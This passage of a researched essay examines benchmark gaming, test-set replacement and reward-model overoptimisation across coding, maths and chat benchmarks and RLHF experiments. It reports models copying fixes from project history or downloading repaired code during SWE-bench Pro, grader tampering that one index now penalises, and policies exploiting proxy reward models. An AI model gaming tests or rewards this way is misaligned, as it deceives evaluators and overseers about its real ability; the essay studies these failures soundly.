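They also attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks. For each benchmark, they chose two existing models that made different mistakes and built thousands of "routers", each of which used a random rule to decide which model would answer each question. They then used the feedback to pick the routers that seemed to do well and combined them by majority vote into a final router.

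They compared two kinds of feedback. With a single score, the attacker saw a result only when a router set a new record for the overall average. With detailed feedback, the attacker saw a router's score on every criterion, unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on all of them and better on at least one. The table shows how often the final router ranked first on the reused questions but not on questions that the attacker had received no feedback about:

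| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused questions | Falsely first, detailed feedback | Falsely first, single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | | | 95.2% | 48.5% |

The final router did not rank first on the other questions in any of the trials, so every first place came from luck and leaked information.

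A single score was safer than detailed feedback on every benchmark, but the attacker still falsely ranked first in almost half of the single-score trials. Requiring a clear improvement helped more with a single score. On HELM Capabilities, a half-point margin cut false wins from 56.0% to 8.4% with a single score, but only from 93.2% to 66.8% with detailed feedback. However, larger margins can hide real improvements.

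The attacks used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the other benchmarks, so a strict limit on submissions would make such attacks harder. Allouah and Duchi don't establish how often ordinary development would run into this weakness. Developers normally try to improve a model and do not submit thousands of random combinations. But the ImageNet result comes from a benchmark with one main score, so it can't show that benchmarks with many criteria are equally safe.

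### What a refresh resets

Replacing a test set's questions makes the information developers have gathered about those particular questions useless. The final routers in Allouah and Duchi's attacks ranked first on the reused questions but not on others, because the patterns they exploited existed only in the reused ones.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, looked for the same effect in a milder practice: using the test itself to choose settings such as how fast a model learns. They trained 36,000 models to compare this with choosing settings on separate data. On CIFAR-10, another image benchmark, choosing on the test raised scores by only about 0.1 points, and the gain did not carry over to 2,000 new images. On three small language tasks, the average gain per model ranged from 0.2 to 2.8 points.

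When every developer used the test to choose settings, the best model on each of the five benchmarks stayed the same. When only one developer did, 18 of the 40 models overtook a rival. Even a small inflation gap can matter if only some developers exploit the test. The study covers an easy case, however, because the researchers drew the settings at random instead of using earlier scores to decide what to try next.

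Skills and methods that work on the whole type of task still work when the test set is replaced. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI agents act as researchers, building models on eight datasets and repeatedly checking them against the same validation data. The models' scores on separate data stayed close to their validation scores. The agents did as well, or slightly better, when told only whether a model had beaten the previous best.

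Another agent then summarised each successful method in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A fresh agent received the summary and the training data but not the validation data. It came within 5% of the original result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. A method that fits into so few words can't contain much information about particular questions.

The researchers then gave agents full access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate data. In all 38, a fresh agent given a summary of up to 128 tokens failed to reproduce the advantage.

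Benchmark designers can plan ahead to replace their test sets. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, advises organisers to keep several test sets and, after each round, make the old one available for development. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai legal questions, has 672 questions in reserve in case the hidden test leaks.

Keeping some questions in reserve helps if someone publishes the hidden questions, but splitting a fixed supply of questions into several tests does not reduce the worst-case leak through scores. With 10,000 questions and 100 submissions, the adaptive rate is √(100/10,000), or 10 percentage points. If the organisers split the questions into two tests of 5,000 and use each for 50 submissions, the rate is √(50/5,000), which is still 10 points. To lower it, they need more questions, fewer submissions or less detailed feedback.

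Refreshing a test set also doesn't separate useful skill from a trick that works on every question of the same type. ImageNet developers learned to classify photographs, the skill the benchmark was meant to measure, and their progress carried over to new photographs. In the school district that Koretz and his colleagues studied, much of the advantage that remained on new questions disappeared when the format changed.

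## What AI developers do when a benchmark is replaced

Developers who tuned their models toward an old benchmark have the same commercial reasons to tune toward its replacement. Outsiders rarely see them do it, because companies publish little about their training data. The available evidence is indirect and consists of scores before and after a change, traces of memorised answers, and audits of the new tests. It is most complete for coding benchmarks, whose makers and users have replaced the leading test several times since 2024 and have usually explained why.

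### From SWE-bench to SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench appeared in 2023 with 2,294 tasks drawn from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives the model a project's code and a real report of a bug or missing feature, and the model has to change the code to address the report. Hidden tests check that the change works and that nothing else has broken. The project's programmers wrote most of these tests to go with their own fix.

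OpenAI made the first replacement because it thought SWE-bench underestimated its models' coding ability, not because of gaming. It uses coding scores to help judge how dangerous its models could be. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives the example of a task whose tests required a warning in exact words that the task description never mentioned. OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks, discarded 68.3% of them, and kept 500 of the rest for the new benchmark, SWE-bench Verified.

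GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on its replacement, which gave a more accurate score. Easier tasks may explain some of the rise, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if OpenAI had removed impossible tasks.

OpenAI warned at the time that models trained on web text had probably seen some of the tasks. The new benchmark had the same problem, because all 500 of its tasks came from the old one.

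By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, and OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two faults, one of which is that some tasks were unfair. Engineers audited 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed and found that at least 59.4% were still unfair. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every fair task and no unfair ones would score about 84%.

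The other fault was contamination. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and give them hints over up to 15 turns. For some tasks, each of the three could reproduce the original fix or details of the task word for word. This shows that their training data included some of the tasks, but not how much that raised their scores.

The two faults also made each other worse. In one task, the tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the report did not specify. GPT-5.2 supplied it after recalling when the project had introduced it. A model without that information could have written a working fix and still failed the tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points on a 500-task benchmark, slightly more than the 6 points by which the best score had risen in the previous six months.

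### SWE-bench Pro

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) had already built a successor, *SWE-Bench Pro*, to be harder and less contaminated. They took tasks from projects whose licences may deter companies from training on the code, and from private code bought from start-ups. They published 731 tasks, reported scores on another 276 that they kept private, and held back 858 to check for overfitting later.

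Models that had scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified scored at most 23.3% on the new benchmark's published tasks. This drop is not a reliable measure of gaming, because the new tasks also required larger changes. In SWE-bench Verified, 161 of the 500 tasks needed a change of only one or two lines. The new benchmark excluded small changes, and its average solution altered 107 lines across four files.

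When OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026, it had found some contamination there too, but much less than in the old benchmark, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. SWE-bench Pro was designed to reduce contamination, and it was still doing so about five months after its release.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the published tasks still rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Models improved a great deal in that time, so much of the rise may be real. A smaller rise on the held-back tasks would suggest that scores on the published tasks are inflated.

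Another reason for doubt is that many of the published tasks appear to be broken. In OpenAI's audit, an AI-assisted review judged 27.4% of them broken, and human reviewers judged 34.1% broken. If OpenAI's overall estimate of 30% is right, sound tasks can contribute at most 70 points to a score, so at least 10 of the 80.3 points came from broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete fix passes. Others have tests that check for something the instructions leave out, and a model can pass these by guessing well or by having seen the answer.

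Auditors disagree about whether overly strict or lax tests are more common. OpenAI's reviewers most often chose lax tests as the main problem for only 9.4% of the benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, reports that lax tests were the most frequent problem. One task was to let users register without an email address, but its tests always supplied one. The disagreement matters because overly strict tests understate models' abilities, while lax tests overstate them.

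OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, less than five months after making it. By then developers had moved to the new benchmark. Companies were using its scores to choose coding tools, as Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026) points out, so developers still had a commercial stake in scoring well.

### Copied answers and different tools

Some models had also found the answers inside the test. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, ran SWE-bench Pro itself. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how a model with ordinary command-line access could search the project's saved history for the fix or download the repaired code. CAIS hid the history and blocked the main website that hosts such code, but warned that stronger models might find other ways.

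The model does this during the test, and can do it even if its developer never tuned it toward the benchmark. But a developer who publishes the score benefits whether or not it tuned the model.

CAIS also compared its own results with those the developers had reported:

| Model | CAIS, basic tools | CAIS, OpenAI's coding tool | Developer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
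| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | not tested | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | not tested | 53.4% |

OpenAI reported higher scores than CAIS did, but much of the difference disappeared when CAIS ran the models in the tool OpenAI makes for them. Anthropic reported about the same score as CAIS for one model and a lower score for the other. I see little sign in these figures that developers exaggerated their results. But comparing the scores can't show whether developers tuned their models for the benchmark during training, because that would raise CAIS's scores as well.

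### Four coding tests in seven months

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June, before OpenAI's withdrawal, and switched to DeepSWE, a benchmark from the company Datacurve. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis made the change because some models had copied solutions from a project's history. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* describes Datacurve's own finding that SWE-bench Pro included that history, along with the correct solution.

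DeepSWE has only 113 tasks, but people wrote them from scratch. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that the solutions never become part of the public projects, that models work without internet access, and that handwritten tests check what the code does rather than how it does it.

The ranking changed as soon as DeepSWE replaced SWE-bench Pro in the index. OpenAI's coding tool with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on SWE-bench Pro. After the switch, its overall index rose from 65 to 76, and it overtook Anthropic's tool with Claude Opus 4.8. If the three tests in the index counted equally then, as they do now, its DeepSWE score must have been about 64. By contrast, the order of the models hardly changed when Recht and colleagues collected new photographs for ImageNet. Copying by rivals cannot explain the whole change in the coding index, because GPT-5.5's own score doubled.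 SWE-bench Pro may have marked many of GPT-5.5's correct solutions as wrong, or the two tests may require different skills.

Artificial Analysis replaced DeepSWE in its Coding Agent Index after about four months. The version history in *Coding Agent Index Methodology* shows that FrontierCode, from the AI company Cognition, took its place in October 2026, and that a second version of FrontierCode followed in November. FrontierCode's predecessors tested whether code works. Cognition argues in *Introducing FrontierCode* that models have shown they can write correct code, and that a benchmark should now measure whether a project's maintainers would accept it, including its style and whether it changes only what it needs to.

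FrontierCode changes what is measured, so developers who had tuned only for passing tests would have to change their approach. But an AI judge now does part of the grading, and a developer could learn what that judge scores highly without learning what maintainers want.

The index has also changed its scoring rules without changing the tasks. Since August, it has given a zero to any attempt on one of its other tests in which the model looks up the answer or tampers with the grading. The new FrontierCode has similar checks. In November, that other test's graders began running the model's code in a separate process with fewer privileges, which makes tampering harder. A developer gains nothing from a trick that these checks catch, whether or not the tasks are new.

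### Correcting Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of very hard questions from many academic fields, made by CAIS and the data company Scale AI. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best score was 8%. By November 2026, Anthropic had reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools.

Some of that rise was bound to happen. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, object that the organisers picked five models and kept only questions that all five got wrong. Some of those wrong answers were bad luck, so the starting scores were too low, just as top scorers who were lucky on one test score lower on a second. Newer models also had an advantage over the five because the organisers hadn't selected questions that the newer models got wrong.

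The exam had errors too. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of its answers in chemistry and biology. The exam's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions, and Artificial Analysis uses it as one of the nine tests in its general index. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond in October 2026.

HLE-Diamond resembles SWE-bench Verified more than SWE-bench Pro, because its purpose is to correct the exam rather than to counter developers' familiarity with it. Correcting a wrong answer key raises the scores of models that gave the right answer and lowers the scores of any that had memorised the wrong one. Otherwise, whatever developers have learned from the remaining questions is as useful as before. The 68% and the 74.2% come from different models under different conditions, so comparing them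 does not show which version is harder.

### Fresh copies and practised question types

The simplest way to test whether a model has memorised answers is to write new questions of the same kind. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their new set, GSM1k, matched the original's style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on it, though the leading models' scores fell little. The drop tended to be larger for models that assigned higher probability to the text of the original questions.

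Annual mathematics competitions have since provided new questions that don't have to imitate an old test. *MathArena* (Balunović et al., 2025) found strong signs of contamination in scores on a 2024 competition, but the best models also did well on harder competitions held after their release. Together with GSM1k, this suggests that memorising questions inflates some scores but accounts for only a small part of the strongest models' mathematical ability.

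New versions of a benchmark don't reveal another kind of preparation, which Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call training on the test task. A developer who expects four-option science questions can train a model on thousands of similar questions that aren't in the benchmark. The model gets better at that type of question, so its score doesn't drop when the benchmark's questions are replaced with new ones of the same type.

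Coding benchmarks are open to this too. Deng and colleagues mention research showing that tasks like those in SWE-bench can be used to train models by reward as well as to test them. A developer can make more such tasks from any project that keeps its old reports, fixes and tests. SWE-bench Pro used new projects but kept the same basic format of a report, a body of code and hidden tests, so any skill models had gained by practising this format would have helped from the first day. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, relay the suspicion that developers choose training examples that closely resemble SWE-bench, with effects similar to memorisation.

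It is hard to say when this counts as gaming. A model should get better at fixing real bugs if it practices fixing them, but it may not if it practices guessing what hidden tests check.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model the same practice before testing it. If one model scores 70% and another 55%, but they score 71% and 70% after identical practice, most of the original gap came from preparation. When the researchers did this with openly available language models, newer models largely lost their advantage over older ones trained with similar computing power. The adjustment makes comparisons fairer but doesn't show how useful the models would be at work. It also requires access to the models' parameters, which most leading developers don't provide.

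### Reported and unreported benchmarks

If developers tune toward the benchmarks they advertise, their models should look stronger on those than on benchmarks nobody advertises. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested this. Their method puts every model and every benchmark on one scale:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With enough overlapping results, researchers can estimate all these values together, even though no model has taken every benchmark.

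The researchers divided benchmarks created since 2024 into two groups. At least one of eight large AI companies had published a result on each of the nine benchmarks in the first group, while none had published results on the ten in the second. The researchers then estimated each model's capability separately from each group, placing one benchmark in both groups to put the estimates on the same scale. They repeated this with different shared benchmarks.

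On average, models looked 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks. The leading models were improving by about 0.55 units a year, so the difference equals a little over two and a half months of progress. Random divisions of the same benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large or larger. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, so the result is not statistically significant.

This is the broadest evidence that gaming is modest, but several kinds of gaming would escape it:

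- If tuning raises every model's score on a benchmark equally, the method treats the benchmark as easier and leaves the capabilities unchanged.
- One company's heavy tuning can disappear in an average over many.
- Training on a type of task raises scores on unreported benchmarks of the same type.
- A company may tune toward a benchmark and then not publish the result, which puts the benchmark in the wrong group.

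The researchers also left out systems built to do well on one benchmark, because these would have distorted the capability estimates. With only 19 benchmarks, they could easily have missed a moderate difference. Google DeepMind, one of the eight companies, funded the research, and two of its staff were co-authors.

Individual results differ between companies. Anthropic's Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a test of recognising places from images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things. Anthropic might have tuned its models to the benchmark, or it might have worked harder on coding because customers pay for it.

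### Private testing on a chat leaderboard

Chatbot Arena has no fixed questions. A visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The benchmark is in effect refreshed with every vote, so models can hardly have trained on its questions beforehand.

Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that large companies could still gain an unfair advantage. The Arena let developers test unreleased models privately and choose which to publish. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, which companies can use to learn what its voters like.

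If private ratings had a typical random error of 10 points, luck alone would make the highest-rated of 27 equally good versions appear about 20 points better than it was. New votes after release would remove that advantage, but not a version's real appeal to Arena voters, which may come from flattery or formatting.

The Arena's operators disputed the paper's account, saying that private testing was open to all developers, that one company's decision to test more versions was not unfair to others, and that the rankings reflected real people's preferences. The last point is strong if the leaderboard is only meant to measure what its visitors prefer, but weaker if customers use the ranking to judge which model is most capable.

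Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has since conceded part of the criticism. Branford and Kraft quote him as saying that the Llama 4 results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. This is compatible with Ho and colleagues' small average effect, because the effect could still be large at particular companies and times.

### Which benchmarks last

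Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 language benchmarks to see which could still tell the best models apart. They call a benchmark saturated when it no longer can. Their saturation index, which runs from 0 to 1, compares the score gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models with the random error expected in that gap. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, which they class as high saturation.

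Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, although the trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Using free-response questions instead of multiple choice made no clear difference, much as Kentucky's written tests failed to prevent score inflation.

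Keeping the questions private made no clear difference either, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to conclude that secrecy doesn't help.

Larger tests were less saturated, but this is partly because of how the index is calculated. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best scores 86%, the index is about 0.47 with 10,000 questions and about 0.86 with 400, because only the estimated error changes. Adding questions makes small differences easier to detect without making a benchmark harder to game.

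A benchmark can also saturate because models have really improved, as can happen with other measures, and a heavily gamed benchmark may still separate models well if some developers game it more than others. The study is therefore more useful for judging when a benchmark needs replacing than for predicting whether developers will game its replacement.

### Rolling benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues recommend refreshing benchmarks regularly, but they recorded each benchmark's properties only once and did not measure the effects of refreshing. The main argument for refreshes is that they reduce contamination, since a model cannot have memorised a question written after its training ended.

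Wohnig and colleagues say that LiveBench, a set of tasks in areas such as mathematics and coding, is updated monthly and that its questions are published after use. They think this slows leaks but point out that it depends on one small team's willingness to continue. They propose a larger system in which many contributors write secret questions, models take the test in a sealed environment, and the organisers retire a fixed share of the questions each round.

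Comparing scores over time becomes harder when the questions keep changing. If this month's questions are 5 points harder, a model that has improved by 5 points will get the same score as before. Organisers can keep some old questions to link the rounds, but if scores on those questions are inflated, the comparison will be too, as in school tests. Retesting older models on the new questions avoids this, as long as those models are still available.

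Ho and colleagues tested how well scores on single benchmarks predicted models' time horizons, a measure based on how long people need for the tasks a model can complete. Predictions based on LiveBench scores were worse than guessing the average. Those based on SWE-bench Verified, which nobody refreshed, were equally bad by that standard. The number of models was small, so this may be chance, but fresh questions evidently do not ensure that a score predicts much else.

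Automatic updating would make benchmarks easy to refresh. The SWE-bench family could in principle grow without limit, because programmers fix new bugs every day. But programmers write their tests to check one particular fix, and OpenAI blames this practice for many of the broken tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. People reviewed every task in both benchmarks but did not catch all the broken ones.

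Handwritten tasks avoid this source of error but cost more, so there are fewer of them. With 113 tasks, a score of 64% has a standard error of up to 4.5 points, which is larger than many of the gaps between leading models. *SWE-bench Verified* had more than four times as many tasks, but Epoch AI's page for it now carries the label "Flawed". Organisers who replace a coding test every few months may have to choose between many tasks they cannot fully check and too few to separate the best models.

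## Replacing the reward model during training

Studies of benchmarks have to estimate how much of a score comes from gaming, because nobody knows a model's true ability. Experiments on training by reward can avoid this problem by using a large reward model in place of human judgement. Researchers train smaller reward models to predict the large model's choices, then train a policy on a small model's scores. The policy is never trained on the large model's score, called the gold score, so researchers can use the gold score to audit every answer. They can then replace the small model and measure how both scores change.

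### How the two scores come apart

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set the pattern for these experiments. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, and their small models, called proxies, had between 3 million and 3 billion. As they trained a policy on a proxy, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose, peaked and fell. This happens in stages:

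1. The policy's first answers resemble the ones the proxy learned from, so the proxy rates them fairly well and both scores rise.
2. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, including some that the proxy overrates.
3. The answers become less like the proxy's examples, and its errors grow. If longer answers were usually better in the examples, the proxy may go on rewarding length after it has stopped helping.
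4. Eventually the policy gains more from the proxy's errors than from better answers, and the gold score falls.

Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved by its KL divergence from the original policy. This is zero when both give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the probabilities change. If d is its square root, the gold score R in their training runs roughly followed

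R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. Larger proxies had a smaller β. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.3, the gold score is 2.6 at a distance of 5, peaks at about 3.1 near 10, and falls back to zero near 28.

The formula also gives a prediction for replacement. Suppose the policy travels a total distance of 20, and the researchers train a new proxy on fresh comparisons at the start of each round:

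| Rounds | Distance per round | Final gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 8.6 |
| 4 | 5 | 10.3 |

Each replacement should help, but by less than the one before. This prediction depends on α and β staying the same in every round and on the distances adding up. Gao and colleagues did not test it, and they expected it to fail if the rounds became too short. Replacement also would not change the α term, so it would not recover what the policy loses by selecting answers that scored well through random error, as some top scorers on a test do through luck.

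Fresh comparisons matter because a proxy that fits old answers as well as it can may still score new ones wrongly. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that this can happen even with unlimited training data if the proxy is not flexible enough to match human preferences exactly.

### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated replacement directly. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their proxies 70 million or 160 million, and their gold model 7 billion. Each round went as follows:

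1. The latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. The gold model picked the better answer in each pair.
3. A new proxy learned from these choices.
4. The policy trained on the new proxy's scores for 6,000 steps.

They ran four rounds and repeated almost every design with 8 random seeds. During training they checked both scores on 2,000 instructions that were not used to train the policy.

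In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, and it ended below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that divergence for every method of combining the feedback, as long as the policy restarted from its original state each round. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round. Most designs gained little after the third round, and all designs still showed some overoptimisation.

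Comparing average scores also misses part of the problem. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, and found that they diverged again in every round once the policy had changed enough, with the fastest divergence in the first round.

### Adding feedback or discarding it

A new proxy can learn from only the newest comparisons, a sample of the same size from all rounds, or every comparison collected. Wolf and colleagues tried all three, restarting the policy each time. Using every comparison worked best, with the clearest lead at KL divergences between 50 and 200. The sample from all rounds came second, slightly ahead of the newest comparisons alone.

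The newest-only proxy in round four learned from 1,000 comparisons, as many as the first proxy, but the policy trained on it did much better. So replacing old feedback with feedback on current answers helps even when the amount stays the same, though this was the one design with only 4 seeds. Mixing in older rounds without adding more comparisons made little difference. The pooled proxy had 4,000 comparisons by round four, which probably explains most of its advantage.

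Some of the improvement across the pooled rounds may therefore have little to do with replacement. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. If the same was true here, the first proxy was short of data, and 3,000 more comparisons of the original policy's answers might have helped too. A single round with 4,000 comparisons would have tested this.

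Adding more data also has limits. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and found that the highest achievable gold score grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain is proportional to that quantity, increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to 4,000 raises the gain by about 10%, and increasing it from 4,000 to 16,000 raises the gain by another 8%.

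That law concerns the peak, but much of Wolf and colleagues' gain came after it, where the first round collapsed and later rounds did not. Aouad and colleagues also fixed their comparisons in advance and picked the best of many answers instead of training a policy, so the law does not cover the benefit of fresh comparisons of a changing policy's answers.

### Resetting the policy

After replacing the proxy, researchers must decide what to do with the policy trained on the old one. Wolf and colleagues reset it to its original state, carried it over unchanged, or started it partway between its previous starting point and its latest state.

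Restarting the policy was the safest approach. Two of their designs trained the proxies on the same kind of mixed sample and differed only in whether the policy was restarted or carried over. The restarted policy improved in every round. The carried-over policy overoptimised again in round two, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in rounds three or four, even though it had a new proxy each time. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in its answers. Training can reinforce only answers that the policy produces, so a better proxy helps little once the policy has almost stopped producing good ones.

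Starting partway gave steady improvement, but after four rounds it still performed worse than restarting, and it could not recover the runs that had overoptimised most. It worked better with larger proxies, which are harder to overoptimise, because the policy had less to recover from. But restarting also discards whatever the policy had really learned.

These results make the prediction in the table look optimistic. Adding the distances together amounts to carrying the policy over between rounds, which failed here. But Gao and colleagues imagined splitting a fixed distance into shorter rounds, each ending before much damage was done, whereas Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps in every round. A carried-over policy might do well if each round stopped near the peak, which is why Wolf and colleagues recommend early stopping.

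*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) provides some support for this. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the policy moves away from a reference policy, usually the original one. The paper's method keeps the penalty but periodically updates the reference to a more recent policy, without resetting the policy itself. This worked better than keeping the old reference and weakening the penalty. The paper suggests this is because the policy stays close to answers that the reward model was still scoring accurately.

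Schools and companies have no real equivalent of restarting a training run. After an authority replaces a test, teachers still know how to coach students, and a school that dropped history to make time for vocabulary still lacks its history teacher.

### Averaging several reward models

Instead of replacing a reward model, developers can use several at once. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained groups of five on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, by taking the lowest, or by taking the mean and subtracting a penalty for disagreement. An invented example shows how the methods differ:

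| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bad, overrated by one model | 6, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.2 | 0 | −1.7 |
| Bad, overrated by all five | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The mean ranks the second answer above the good one because one large error is enough to raise the mean. The other two methods avoid this mistake, but none of the three catches the third answer.

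In some experiments, Coste and colleagues made a quarter of the gold model's choices wrong to imitate disagreement between human raters. When they used the proxies to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers under these conditions, the mean still led to overoptimisation, but the two cautious methods did not. When they trained a policy, the cautious methods reduced overoptimisation, but preventing it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original policy. With a single proxy, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

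Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less successful with reward models trained on human preferences. They found several kinds of gaming that all five models rewarded:

- About 8% of the answers in the preference data for a helpful assistant were lists, but after training about half of the policy's answers were.
- Summaries doubled in length and copied much more of the original text.
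- When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

Groups of reward models did better when the models already differed in their earliest training, on general text, than when they differed only in how they learned the preferences. In one test of picking the best answer, answers chosen by the more varied group's mean score won 90% of comparisons with the original policy's answers, against 87.3% for the less varied group and 85.3% for single models. However, all the models learned from the same preference data, so they could share its faults.

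The two studies probably disagree because Coste and colleagues' proxies were trained to copy a gold model, and many of the proxies' errors came from chance. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that if each model's score is the true score plus its own random error, and the errors average zero, then training on the mean of enough models works as well as training on the true score. Averaging does not remove an error that all the models share, however many models are used.

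Their analysis also shows why small rating errors can have large effects. Under the optimal policy, overrating an answer by δ multiplies its odds against a correctly rated answer by e^(δ/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original policy. An error of δ = 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7 when λ is 1 and by about 55 when λ is 0.25.

Wolf and colleagues combined the newest proxy with those from earlier rounds, using either the mean or the lowest of their scores. With 70-million-parameter proxies, this did about as well as using the newest alone. With 160-million-parameter proxies, both methods came close to the results of pooled feedback by round four. Keeping old feedback helped at the smaller size, but keeping old proxies helped only when each proxy was better to begin with.

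### Larger models in 2026

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter policy to reply to patients as a counsellor. Their reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' judgements. They had no gold model, so they audited the policy with MindEval, a benchmark of mental-health conversations that several of them had helped create. The reward kept rising, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. By the end, about 60% of replies began with "Okay". In a parallel experiment on creative writing, almost every story contained the word "galactic".

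They then retrained the reward model to correct the faults they had found. They added about 15,000 new comparisons to the original 30,000 or so, each pairing an answer free of the listed bad habits with one that had at least one of them. When they trained a policy with the new reward model, the MindEval score again rose and then fell as the reward climbed, and the policy's habits were mostly different from the old ones. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one on held-out comparisons (78.6% versus 78.5%), so an ordinary accuracy check would not have shown whether it was harder to game.

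This is the clearest case in AI training of gaming moving to a new metric, even though the researchers kept all the old feedback. But they replaced the reward model only once, and the replacement may have been weak. A rule based on known bad habits chose the preferred answers, and only from those the old reward model already rated highly. In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, by contrast, the gold model judged new answers in every round. Also, although the pattern returned, the decline may not have been as large as before.

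Baldo and colleagues got better results by adding to the metric while training continued. Every five steps, a separate language model looked through 32 recent answers for repeated habits that the reward model seemed to favour, and could write one new penalty. Another model checked every answer against the current list and deducted 0.5 for each match. These are the results over 200 steps:

| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Final score |
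|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Creative writing, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

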